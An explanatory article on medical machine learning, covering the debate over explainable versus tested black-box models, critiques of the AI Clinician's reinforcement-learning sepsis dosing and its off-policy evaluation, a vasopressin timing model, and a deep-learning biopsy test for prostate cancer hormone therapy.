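Aspirin dates from 1897, and doctors prescribed it for decades before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which promote pain and inflammation. Prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, so the discovery explained why aspirin can cause ulcers. It also gave chemists a target for new painkillers. But the discovery has not shown which stroke patients benefit most from aspirin, and neither have the machine learning methods that Chen and colleagues tested.

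### London's case for testing over explaining

The philosopher Alex John London used both drugs in a 2019 argument against requiring medical models to be explainable. Its steps are:

1. Demanding an explanation makes sense where experts understand the causes well. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand, and the explanation is good evidence that it will.
2. Medicine is not like that. Doctors used aspirin for most of a century, and lithium for half of one, without knowing how they worked.
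3. The theories that medicine does have are often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and retinol had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not.
4. Randomised trials can show that a treatment works without any theory of how. Their results are therefore often more reliable than the theories that people offer to explain them.
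5. Doctors' own judgement is opaque too. They adjust treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses in ways that they can't fully spell out, and equally qualified colleagues might decide differently.

London concludes that tested accuracy and reliability should matter more than explanation, and that choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it may cause deaths. Regulators should approve a model only for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific illnesses. Before hospitals adopt a model, researchers should compare it with standard care in trials that measure outcomes important to patients.

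The history of lithium supports the second and fourth steps well. But "accuracy" means something different for a treatment than for a diagnosis, because no record shows how a patient would have fared on a treatment they did not receive. London recognises this and warns that patterns in records do not show how to improve anyone's outcome. The argument therefore does not support a treatment model that has only matched past records, however closely.

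London also rejects the usual lesson of the asthma story, arguing that the pneumonia model correctly predicted deaths under standard care and that the mistake would have been to use it for a purpose it hadn't been tested for. That is true, but the Pittsburgh team found the problem by reading a simpler model's rules, whereas a trial would have revealed it through the deaths of asthma patients.

### Chan's reply

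Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, accepts that doctors may prescribe lithium but denies that this justifies relying on a black box. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium knows which facts count in its favour: the patient has unstable moods and resembles the people in the trials, a known proportion of whom did well. A black box gives the doctor a recommendation and perhaps a probability of success, but not the facts about the patient that led to the recommendation.

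The doctor could look up trials of the recommended drug. If they show that it works for the patient's illness, Chan has no objection, because the doctor then has independent grounds for prescribing it. The model has acted like a spellchecker, flagging something the doctor can confirm. But a powerful model is attractive largely because it might find treatments no doctor would think of. Suppose one recommends a blood pressure drug for a patient with depression. The trials show only that the drug lowers blood pressure, so the doctor has no mechanism or trial evidence to support using it for depression.

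Chan would allow an unexplained treatment only when the patient is in a desperate situation, has little to lose and gives informed consent. Otherwise, Chan argues, doctors owe patients an explanation. Patients need one to choose between treatments, and it can help them keep taking a drug that has unpleasant side effects.

Doctors have also tried treatments without clearly explaining why. Carbamazepine was an epilepsy drug when the Japanese psychiatrist Okuma tried it in bipolar disorder and published a controlled study in 1973. Belmaker asked Okuma about his reasoning at a conference in 1982 and did not get a clear answer. Psychiatrists now use carbamazepine as a mood stabiliser, although the research on it remains limited. Okuma's study could begin to show whether the drug worked, and a clearer account of his reasoning would have added little. The same would be true if the idea had come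 from a black-box model.

Chan is therefore right that doctors should not routinely act on untested recommendations, but such recommendations mainly lack a trial. London's standard would also exclude them, since nobody has tested them for the use in question. The two disagree about a black box that has passed a good trial. London would use it, while Chan would still object that the doctor can't tell the patient why it chose this treatment. But the doctor could say that patients treated on its advice did better than others, which is close to what a psychiatrist can say about lithium.

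A successful trial of a whole model can still hide bad recommendations. Suppose 1,000 patients follow a model's advice. For 950 of them, the model chooses among standard drugs better than doctors would, and 30 fewer patients die. For the other 50 patients, it recommends drugs that nobody has tried for their illness, and 10 more die. The trial would show 20 fewer deaths overall, so researchers would count the model as a success. They would have to examine the unusual recommendations separately to find the harm, and 50 patients may be too few to show it clearly.

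### A fixed drug in a group anyone can describe

The lithium trials tested one substance in the kind of patients other doctors could recognise. A 1973 trial included by Severus and colleagues enrolled 205 people aged 17 to 60 whose latest episode had been manic, and aimed for blood lithium levels between 0.5 and 1.4 milliequivalents per litre. A psychiatrist in another country can compare a patient with that description, measure lithium in the patient's blood, and see that the trial included nobody aged 75, for example. The possible ALS subgroup is also easy to define, because a genetic test identifies its members.

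Hayes, Ben Abdesslem and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting maintenance lithium response for bipolar disorder from electronic health records*, investigated whether machine learning could predict who would respond better to lithium or to olanzapine, an antipsychotic. They used British primary care records, including those of 19,106 people prescribed lithium. If a model nobody could explain succeeded at this task, psychiatrists could use it to decide who should take lithium, but they would not know how it chose patients or how the drug works.

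Researchers can still run a trial of a model they cannot explain, but the result applies only to that version of the model and that kind of data. Lithium carbonate is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model may select different patients after its developers retrain it or a hospital changes how it records a diagnosis. Because there is no written description of the patients it selected before, nobody could spot the change by checking the new patients against it.

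Doctors can also get some feedback on how well lithium works in individual patients. Bipolar disorder recurs, so a psychiatrist can compare a patient's years on the drug with the years before, as Cade did when his first patient relapsed and recovered. Such comparisons can mislead, since the illness also changes by itself, but they come closer than usual to showing how the same person does with and without the drug.

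### Intellectual debt

Zittrain (2019) uses the term "intellectual debt" for what people take on when they accept answers that work without trying to find out why. Zittrain counts aspirin as an example until 1995, when researchers had worked out in more detail how it acts. Zittrain thinks it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody understands it, but worries about what happens as unexplained answers accumulate and affect one another.

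Researchers can't test every combination of drugs, partly because there are so many. Ten drugs can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, not counting combinations of three or more. As a result, doctors discover some harmful combinations only after the drugs are on sale. Knowing how the drugs work narrows the search. If two drugs depend on the same liver enzyme to clear them from the body, a pharmacologist can predict a harmful interaction before a patient falls ill.

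Models can interact too, because one model's output may change the data that another receives. Even if two models had each passed their own trial, one might recommend a painkiller that strains the kidneys while the other sets the dose of a second drug from last week's kidney test. Zittrain gives a real example involving two Amazon sellers of a used biology book. One set its price at 99.83% of the other's, while the other set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Each round of updates raised the prices by about 27%, and the cheaper copy reached $1.7 million. A biologist who noticed the prices could work out what had happened because both rules were simple, but this would have been much harder if two black boxes had set the prices.

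Unexplained models can also fail in cases nobody thought to test. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, yet Google's image recognition program identified it as guacamole. Researchers have similarly fooled programs that classify skin lesions. A theory of how something works gives more warning than a record of past successes, because people can notice when the theory no longer fits the facts and become cautious.

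Lithium shows that decades of work may not be enough to explain a treatment, though calling the missing explanation a debt suggests that someone will eventually supply it. With lithium, the lack of an explanation is at least fairly easy to manage, because doctors everywhere use the same substance and can pool what they learn about its harms, such as the kidney damage that has led some long-term patients to dialysis. Hospitals may use different machine learning models and replace them every few years, so experience with one model reveals less about another. Zittrain proposes keeping track of where people rely on unexplained answers, and depositing widely used algorithms and their data where academics can study them.

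## Sepsis: learning drug and fluid doses from past records

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening damage to the organs. Besides antibiotics, doctors in intensive care give patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. Nobody knows how much of each an individual patient needs, and doctors' choices vary widely. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of both every four hours.

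Psychiatrists could test lithium against a placebo, but the AI Clinician's developers had only the records of patients whom doctors had treated as they saw fit. They had to estimate from these records how many more patients would have survived if doctors had followed the program's advice. The dispute over the AI Clinician is largely about whether such an estimate can be reliable.

### Turning records into states and doses

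Komorowski and colleagues built the program from 17,083 intensive care admissions for sepsis at a Boston teaching hospital, recorded in a public database called MIMIC-III. They trained it on 80% of these admissions and used the rest to choose the best version. They then tested that version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. These records came from Philips Healthcare, which employed one of the authors.

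For each patient, the team took up to 72 hours of records and cut them into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and the treatments given. A clustering program sorted steps with similar measurements into 750 groups, called states. A patient might spend four hours in state 212 and the next four in state 87, and so on until discharge or death.

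The team also simplified the treatments. They grouped fluid doses into five levels, one for no fluid and four bands that each held a quarter of the non-zero doses in the records. The lowest band covered doses up to 50 millilitres in four hours, and the highest covered doses above 530. They grouped vasopressor doses the same way, which made 5 × 5 = 25 possible combinations.

The program then estimated the chance of moving from one state to another by counting past cases. If 200 patients in one state received a certain combination of doses and 30 of them were in state 87 four hours later, it estimated the chance of that move at 15%. The team discarded moves that appeared fewer than five times, to stop the program from recommending treatments that doctors had hardly ever tried.

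### Calculating the best dose

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions that earn the highest total reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A chess program can learn a policy by trial and error over millions of games, but it would be unethical to let a program experiment on patients that way, so the AI Clinician calculated its policy from the counts in past patient records. It received a reward of 100 if a patient was alive 90 days after admission, a penalty of 100 if the patient died, and nothing at the steps in between.

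The calculation gives each state a value, which is the average reward that patients in that state can expect under a given policy:

V(s) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the patient's current state, a is the dose that the policy gives in that state, and s′ is a state the patient might be in four hours later. T is the chance of moving from s to s′ after that dose, and R is any reward or penalty for reaching s′. The sum covers every possible next state. The discount factor γ was 0.99, so a reward counts for 1% less with each four-hour step of delay.

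Suppose that with one dose, 80% of the patients in a state recover at the next step and 20% die. The value of that dose is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. With another dose, half recover at the next step and the other half move to a state with a value of 70. The value of that dose is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.99 × 70, or about 85. The second dose is better even though fewer patients recover immediately. Reinforcement learning's main attraction in intensive care, where one decision affects the next, is that it takes these later steps into account.

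The program started with a random policy and calculated the value of every state. It then switched each state to the combination of doses with the highest value, recalculated, and repeated this until no switch improved the policy. The result is a table that lists one combination for each of the 750 states.

This procedure finds the best policy for the simplified patients that the counts describe. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) later checked those counts in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' usual treatment, and 22.47% of them died, almost exactly the real rate of 22.5%. This shows that the model reproduces what happened under the doctors' doses, but it could still be wrong about the effects of different doses.

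### A large estimated benefit

The AI Clinician generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients in the Philips database received vasopressors 17% of the time, and following the program's recommendations would have raised this to 30%. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the median value of the doctors' policy at 56.9 and the program's at 84.5, on a scale from −100 to 100.

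The researchers also compared the doses patients had received with those the program would have recommended. The vasopressor doses were very close 58% of the time, and the fluid doses 36% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations and rose as the difference grew.

The team's biological explanation was that starting low doses of vasopressor early may spare patients large volumes of fluid, which other studies had linked to worse outcomes. This is plausible, and many intensive care doctors had already argued for it. But it explains only the general pattern of the advice, not why one patient should receive more vasopressor than another.

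The estimated benefit is suspiciously large. Ignoring the discount, a value of 84.5 means about 92% of patients survive and 8% die. In the Philips database, 16.4% of patients died in hospital, so the program would have had to halve the death rate. The developers' later estimate was much lower. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, a registry entry for a hospital study, gives a possible 10% relative reduction in mortality, which would lower the death rate from 16.4% to about 14.8%.

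Imperial College London was less cautious in its publicity, announcing in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the program's decisions were as good as or better than doctors' 98% of the time. But a patient's record doesn't show what would have happened under a different treatment.

### When two patients decide the result

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a treatment rule would do from records of patients who were treated under other rules. The AI Clinician's developers did this with weighted importance sampling, which gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the program would have done.

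For each decision, the method divides the probability that the program would choose the dose the patient received by the probability that doctors would choose it for a patient in that state. It then multiplies these ratios together over the whole stay:

w = Π πₑ(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

πₑ is the policy under evaluation, and π_b is the doctors' behaviour. The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' rewards, Σ wR / Σ w.

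If the program always gave its recommended dose, one mismatch with the recorded dose would reduce a patient's weight in the evaluation to zero. The team therefore assumed that the program would give the recommended dose 99% of the time and some other dose 1% of the time.

A hypothetical example shows how few patients may carry much weight. Suppose 100 patients each need three decisions, with only two possible doses each time, and doctors give the program's recommended dose 25% of the time. Each match multiplies a patient's weight by 0.99 / 0.25 = 3.96, and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.01 / 0.75 = 0.013.

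| Decisions that match the advice | Patients | Weight of each patient | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 62.1 | 97.7% |
| 2 | 14 | 0.21 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 42 | 0.0007 | 0.02% |
| 0 | 42 | 0.000002 | almost none |

Suppose that 80 of the 100 patients survive, including both patients in the top row and 11 of the 14 in the next. The doctors' policy has a value of 60, and the program's estimated value is 99. If one of the two patients in the top row had died instead, the doctors' value would fall only to 58, but the program's estimated value would fall to about 1, even though the program and its advice would be the same. If both had died, the same program would have an estimated value of −96.

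Statisticians measure this problem with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². In the example it is 2.1, so the 100 records give about as much information as two patients. Longer stays make the problem worse. With 13 decisions and the same rate of agreement, only one patient in 67 million would match the advice throughout.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) trained a similar sepsis policy on the Boston records and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had received the recommended treatment at every step. Their stays were also much shorter, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients at every step.

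Three of the AI Clinician's developers helped write that critique and a shorter version for doctors. The shorter version, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), concludes that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice. Researchers can evaluate a policy fairly well if it stays close to what doctors already do, but such a policy has less room to improve on their decisions. A policy that departs from normal practice might save more lives, but it is harder to evaluate because fewer patients in the records received the treatment it recommends.

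Assuming that the AI Clinician gives other doses 1% of the time keeps more patients in the calculation, but most of them may have almost no influence, as the invented example shows. The developers also tested how much the result depended on their estimate of the doctors' behaviour. They made 500 estimates by grouping the patients in different ways. In 66.4% of them, the program was clearly better than the doctors, meaning that their confidence limits did not overlap.

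The same difficulty arises outside intensive care. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated a program that recommends drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke. The data covered 44,894 patients, but the effective sample size in one analysis was about 94.

### No treatment looked better than the doctors

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that, oddly, a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment in the developers' original evaluation.

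This happened because of the weighting. When the method evaluates a policy of no treatment, it counts mainly patients who received no treatment, and doctors leave patients untreated when they are not very ill. The estimate for all patients is therefore based mainly on the healthiest ones. Gottesman and colleagues got a similar result with one of their methods.

In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues accepted this explanation for the policy of no treatment but denied that the AI Clinician's score had the same bias. If it had, they argued, the program would mostly have recommended no treatment, but it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This doesn't follow, because a biased score could make the program look better without pushing its doses towards zero. The program calculated its doses from counts of how patients moved between states, and the team used the weighting only afterwards,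 to score 500 versions of the program and choose one.

Jeter and colleagues made a related mistake when they argued that the weighting taught the program to avoid treating very sick patients. The weighting could at most have influenced which of the 500 versions the team chose. But they were right that difficult cases can drop out of the evaluation. If a patient dies after treatment the program would not have recommended, the death counts fully against the doctors but hardly at all against the program, even if the program's choice would have been worse.

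An evaluation method that rates no treatment above intensive care has failed a basic check, so its high score for the AI Clinician is weak evidence. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) later ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis records and found that the results depended heavily on how researchers defined the problem and measured success. Random policies sometimes scored higher than learned ones.

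### Why patients on matching doses survived more often

Patients did best when their doses matched the advice. This finding doesn't depend on the weights, but confounding by indication could produce it even if the advice were useless.

Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the dose each patient received and the dose their own program recommended. The curve was U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero, as one would hope. They then drew the same plot for two obviously bad policies, one that chose doses at random and one that never gave any treatment. The curves had much the same shape, and for vasopressors all three were indistinguishable.

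Doctors give high doses to the sickest patients, who are the most likely to die. If a policy recommends no treatment, the gap between the recommended and actual doses equals the dose the patient received, so mortality rises as the gap widens. The other policies show a similar pattern because most doses are small and a few are very large. Any recommendation below the top band is close to zero compared with the largest doses, so the gap is again roughly the dose the patient received. The AI Clinician divided doses into bands in the same way.

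The developers' plot also used each patient's average gap, which could hide large errors. Komorowski and colleagues pointed out in their reply that a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little would count as a perfect match.

The results for fluids also differed between the databases. Jeter and colleagues noted that patients in the Boston records who received 1.2 litres less than the program recommended died almost twice as often, while in the Philips records the same shortfall seemed to make no difference. The developers replied that the Boston test group had only 3,417 patients and that doctors don't know whether restricting fluids is harmful. Both points are reasonable, but the second weakens the mortality curve as evidence that the recommended amount of fluid was right.

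### What the states leave out

According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), the core problem with learning sepsis treatment from records is that the records only partly capture why doctors treat the sickest patients differently. Researchers lose some information when they turn the records into states, the summaries of a patient's condition that the program learns from. Blood pressure can collapse and recover within minutes, but the AI Clinician uses four-hour summaries. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose pressure plummets and returns to normal after a vasopressor, all within one four-hour step. The summary could show normal pressure and a dose of vasopressor, so the program could learn to give the drug to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours is coarse and called it an initial compromise, since many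 measurements are not available more often.

The grouping is also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 states five times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering program. The later four versions recommended the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. Both tests used fewer states than the AI Clinician's 750, so these figures don't apply to it directly. But a patient's recommended dose should not depend on an arbitrary starting point, and a doctor who saw only one version could not tell that it did.

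Other information never enters the records. When a patient is dying, doctors and relatives may decide to stop treatment and focus on comfort. The vasopressor dose falls and the patient dies, but the record may not include the decision. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that this distorts what programs learn. The share of intensive care deaths that follow such a decision ranges from 0% to 84% across studies. These patients could make low doses of vasopressor look deadly, which would favor a program that recommends higher doses.

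The AI Clinician's developers anticipated this problem. They excluded patients who had received vasopressors, had stopped receiving them by the end of their recorded data, and died within the next 24 hours. This removed the clearest cases, but not patients whose doctors decided never to start vasopressors.

Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the program. It advised no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours. They saw this as evidence that the method fails to learn when patients need vasopressors. But their version differed from the AI Clinician because it used hourly steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. The example therefore shows that such a program can give alarming advice, but not that the AI Clinician did. The AI Clinician's developers also noted that the patient's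 doctors had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose, which suggests unusual circumstances.

The developers defended the system's safety by noting that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. With 25 options to choose from, a treatment given to 5% of patients is not especially rare. But in the other 237 states, at most 5% had received it, which leaves little evidence about how well it works for those patients.

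Jeter and colleagues also wanted to reward the program for keeping blood pressure normal, not only for patients' survival. The developers argued more convincingly against this, citing trials in which treatments improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but did not improve survival, or even reduced it. A program rewarded for good readings might give patients too much fluid or vasopressor to produce those readings.

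### An explanation of the program but not of a dose

The 2018 paper called the AI Clinician's advice "clinically interpretable", and a doctor could look up state 212 in the table and read the dose. But the doctor could not learn from the table why this dose was better than the next one. The state is a cluster based on 48 variables and has no medical name, and the dose depends on thousands of estimated probabilities of moving between states.

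The team produced a post hoc explanation of the program, meaning an approximate account made afterwards by a second method. They trained one set of decision trees to predict when doctors gave each drug and another to predict when the AI Clinician would recommend it. They then measured which variables were most useful for each prediction and found that the program relied mainly on medically sensible ones.

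Jeter and colleagues objected that a list of important variables reveals nothing about the reasoning behind an individual dose. They imagined a policy that copies doctors except that it withdraws treatment from patients with many other illnesses. The list would include those illnesses, which are medically sensible variables to consider, but it would not show that the policy was withdrawing treatment from the patients who had them. Komorowski and colleagues thought the method would usefully draw attention to the illnesses, but agreed that it does not explain the advice for an individual patient. Such an explanation might have helped doctors spot bad advice, like giving a vasopressor to someone whose blood pressure had been normal all day.

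### When to add vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, with the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and may add a second drug, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays low. Guidelines give little help on when to add it. In a later, narrower study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin.

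Researchers trained the model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on another 628 from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others. The reward combined survival with improvements in blood pressure, organ function, lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen) and the dose of norepinephrine.

| In the 227 other hospitals | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who start vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
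| Median time from onset of shock to starting it | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The model would give vasopressin to almost three times as many patients as doctors did, and earlier in their illness. When doctors' decisions matched its recommendations, the odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times as high as when they did not (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91), after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. Importance weighting also favoured the model, by 31 points (15 to 52). But among the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the difference was 15 points (−48 to 129), an interval too wide to show whether the model did better or worse.

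The evidence for this model is better than the evidence for the AI Clinician. The model works in hourly steps, makes only one yes-or-no decision, whether to start vasopressin, and gave consistent results in three outside databases. But of the 2,362 patients for whom both the model and the doctors chose the drug, only 338 started it in the hour the model recommended.

The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal for intensive care doctors, suggests this type of model can better avoid confounding because it combines information that changes over time. This helps only with information in the records, and Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on the source of the infection or how quickly doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess. They calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it was linked to both following the advice and the risk of death by a ratio of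 about 1.46. A factor that strong is easy to imagine. The researchers suggest that doctors who start vasopressin early may also be watching their patients more closely.

To look for hidden bias, the team tested whether following the advice predicted if patients died in an odd-numbered or even-numbered hour, which the advice could not affect. The odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44. This result is compatible with no bias, but also with a bias as large as the reported benefit.

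The result also depended on technical choices. It was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. These checks make the finding less certain but don't refute it, because a real benefit might be harder to detect with coarser time steps.

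In the team's post hoc explanation, the most important inputs were the time since the onset of shock, the degree of organ failure, the norepinephrine dose and the lactate level. The team suggested that early vasopressin might help because patients in septic shock often have too little of their own, and because the drug may help the kidneys filter blood and reduce the need for norepinephrine. In an earlier randomised trial, vasopressin appeared to help more in less severe shock, but the evidence for that difference was weak (interaction test p = 0.10). Doctors have a fairly good idea of which inputs most affect the model's recommendations and a plausible account of how the drug could work, but no reliable evidence that following the model saves lives. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before doctors use the model at the bedside.

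### From records to hospital wards

Imperial College London has planned two studies of the AI Clinician in British hospitals. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes the first, in which the program would run in "shadow mode" in two National Health Service trusts. The doctors on duty would not see its advice, and researchers would compare its recommendations with what those doctors did. Off-duty doctors would also assess the advice. The Imperial College London registry entry gives a target of 15 patients. Such a study can reveal technical faults and dangerous recommendations, but it cannot show whether patients would do better if doctors followed the advice, since nobody follows it during the study.

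The second study would run the program on bedside computers in four intensive care units, giving recommendations in real time. According to Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, the study would enrol a total of 64 patients and doctors to test whether the system is practical. It would exclude patients whose doctors had decided to limit treatment, which avoids the problem of unrecorded decisions to let someone die. The entry describes the study as preparation for a large randomised trial.

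No published randomised trial appears to have tested the AI Clinician, the vasopressin model or a similar program in guiding the treatment of patients with sepsis. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists sepsis programs from several other teams and describes their evaluation as retrospective only. Researchers have shown AI advice to intensive care doctors in simulated cases, as in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), but those experiments measure doctors' decisions, not patients' survival.

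A randomised trial would avoid the problems of weighting and missing information, but it would have to be large. If 16.4% of patients die with usual care and the AI Clinician reduces deaths by a tenth, as its developers hope, a trial would need about 15,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

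## Prostate cancer: a deep-learning test for who benefits from hormone therapy

Doctors often use radiotherapy to treat prostate cancer that has not spread, and they sometimes add hormone therapy. Most prostate cancers need testosterone and related hormones to grow, and hormone therapy stops the body from making them or blocks their effects. It can cause hot flushes, loss of sexual function, muscle loss and weaker bones, and it may harm the heart and brain. Most men who have radiotherapy alone never develop metastases, the tumours that form when cancer spreads to other parts of the body. Many men therefore receive hormone therapy they did not need.

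Doctors decide who should have hormone therapy mainly by estimating how dangerous the cancer is. One guide is the Gleason score, a pathologist's grade of how abnormal the tumour looks under a microscope. The score is a prognostic marker, which means it helps predict the course of the disease but does not show whose cancer will respond best to hormone therapy.

Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, trained a deep-learning model to predict from biopsy images which patients benefit from hormone therapy. Earlier programs had learned to assign Gleason scores, which limited them to features people had already defined. Spratt and colleagues let a neural network find its own features. Unlike the developers of the sepsis programs, they also had a randomised trial in which to test the result. Artera, a company that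 helped fund the study and employed nine of its authors, now sells the test.

### From a biopsy slide to a yes or no

The team used stored biopsy slides from large North American trials run by the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group (RTOG), now part of the research network NRG Oncology. These trials had followed patients for many years, so researchers knew whose cancer had spread. Technicians scanned the slides, and the team cut the images into patches of 256 by 256 pixels. Four trials supplied more than 2.5 million patches.

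A neural network first learned to describe patterns in the tissue using only the patches, with no labels from pathologists or data on how the patients fared. In this method, called self-supervised learning, a program makes two altered copies of a patch, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and the network turns each copy into a list of numbers. The program adjusts the network until copies of the same patch produce similar lists and different patches produce different ones.

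A second model learned how metastasis depended on these image features and on clinical data such as the Gleason score, using the records of 2,024 men from two of the trials. The training data also included each man's treatment, so that the model could compare outcomes with and without hormone therapy. The model outputs a score called delta, which is higher for men it predicts will benefit more from the therapy. Delta is a stand-in for τ(x), the average treatment effect among patients with the same characteristics.

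The team then turned delta into a yes-or-no answer by setting a cutoff at the 67th percentile. The third of men with the highest scores counted as positive and the rest as negative. In the data set aside for tuning, this cutoff gave the largest difference in treatment effect between the two groups, and it also produced groups of a practical size. But men at the 66th and 68th percentiles get opposite answers even though their scores are nearly the same. Comparing two groups also can't show whether the benefit rises steadily with delta or appears only at very high scores.

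### Training groups from two different trials

Ideally, the training data would come from a trial that randomly assigned men to receive hormone therapy or not. RTOG 9408 was such a trial, but the team kept it for the final test. The 974 training patients who had hormone therapy all came from RTOG 9910, which randomly assigned men to 16 or 36 weeks of it. The 1,050 who had radiotherapy alone all came from RTOG 0126, which randomly assigned men to one of two radiation doses. Neither of these two trials randomized whether men received hormone therapy.

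Anything that differed between the two trials could therefore look like an effect of hormone therapy. If the laboratories in RTOG 9910 had stained their slides more darkly, for example, only the men with dark slides, and all of them, would have had hormone therapy. With no overlap, the model would have to predict how men with dark slides fare on radiotherapy alone without data from any such men. The patients' general health or the quality of their care could also have differed. Spratt and colleagues left out two other trials because most patients in those trials were at high risk, unlike the men for whom the test was intended. That was sensible, but it did not make the two remaining groups comparable.

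This weakness makes it less likely that delta measures a real difference in benefit, but it does not bias the final test. If the model had only learned to tell the two training trials apart, the patients it labeled positive and negative in RTOG 9408 should have gained about equally from hormone therapy.

### The randomised test

RTOG 9408 randomly assigned men to radiotherapy alone or to radiotherapy with four months of hormone therapy. Usable biopsy images existed for 1,594 of its 1,974 patients, and the median follow-up was 14.9 years. After finalizing the model, the team gave it to two statisticians, who ran the test. Both statisticians worked for Artera, although Spratt and colleagues call them independent.

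| | Number of men | Metastasis within 15 years, radiotherapy alone | Metastasis within 15 years, with hormone therapy | Men treated to prevent one metastasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 1,594 | 9.8% | 5.9% | 26 |
| Model-positive | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 10 |
| Model-negative | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 200 |

The last column is 100 divided by the difference in percentage points. For model-positive men, the difference was 10.5 points before rounding (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 15.5), so doctors would need to treat about 10 men to prevent one metastasis, and plausibly as few as 6 or as many as 19. For model-negative men, the interval is −2.8 to 3.7 points, so hormone therapy could do anything from causing one metastasis for every 36 men treated to preventing one for every 27.

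The team compared the groups with an interaction test based on hazard ratios, which compare how quickly metastases appear with and without a treatment. The hazard ratio for hormone therapy was 0.34 in model-positive men and 0.92 in model-negative men. In their preprint, Spratt and colleagues report a p-value of 0.01 for the interaction test. The first ratio divided by the second is 0.37, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.78. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

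Among men who had radiotherapy alone, model-positive men developed metastases at almost twice the rate of model-negative men. They would therefore gain more in absolute terms even if hormone therapy cut everyone's risk by the same proportion. Hormone therapy had a hazard ratio of 0.64 in the trial as a whole. If it had worked equally well in both groups, the 15-year risk of metastasis would have fallen from 14.4% to about 9.5% in model-positive men and from 7.4% to about 4.8% in model-negative men. The observed risks with hormone therapy were 4.0% and 6.9%, so the score seems to predict how much men benefit from the treatment as well as their risk of metastasis.

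The percentages correspond to about 125 metastases, of which only about 11 were in model-positive men who had hormone therapy. Five more in that group would have reduced the estimated benefit from 10.5 percentage points to just under 9. The result therefore depends much less on a few patients than the sepsis evaluations did, where two patients could change the conclusion.

### Can model-negative men safely skip hormone therapy?

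Much of the test's appeal lies in sparing men a treatment that won't help them. In the preprint, Spratt and colleagues wrote that over 60% of the trial's intermediate-risk patients "could be spared the morbidity and costs" of hormone therapy. In the published paper, they wrote instead that these men did not benefit from it.

Both versions go further than the evidence. The hazard ratio for model-negative men was 0.92, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.43. That range includes 0.64, the hazard ratio for the whole trial, so these men may have had the same proportional benefit as the trial average. The trial did not detect a benefit in them, but it was too small to rule one out.

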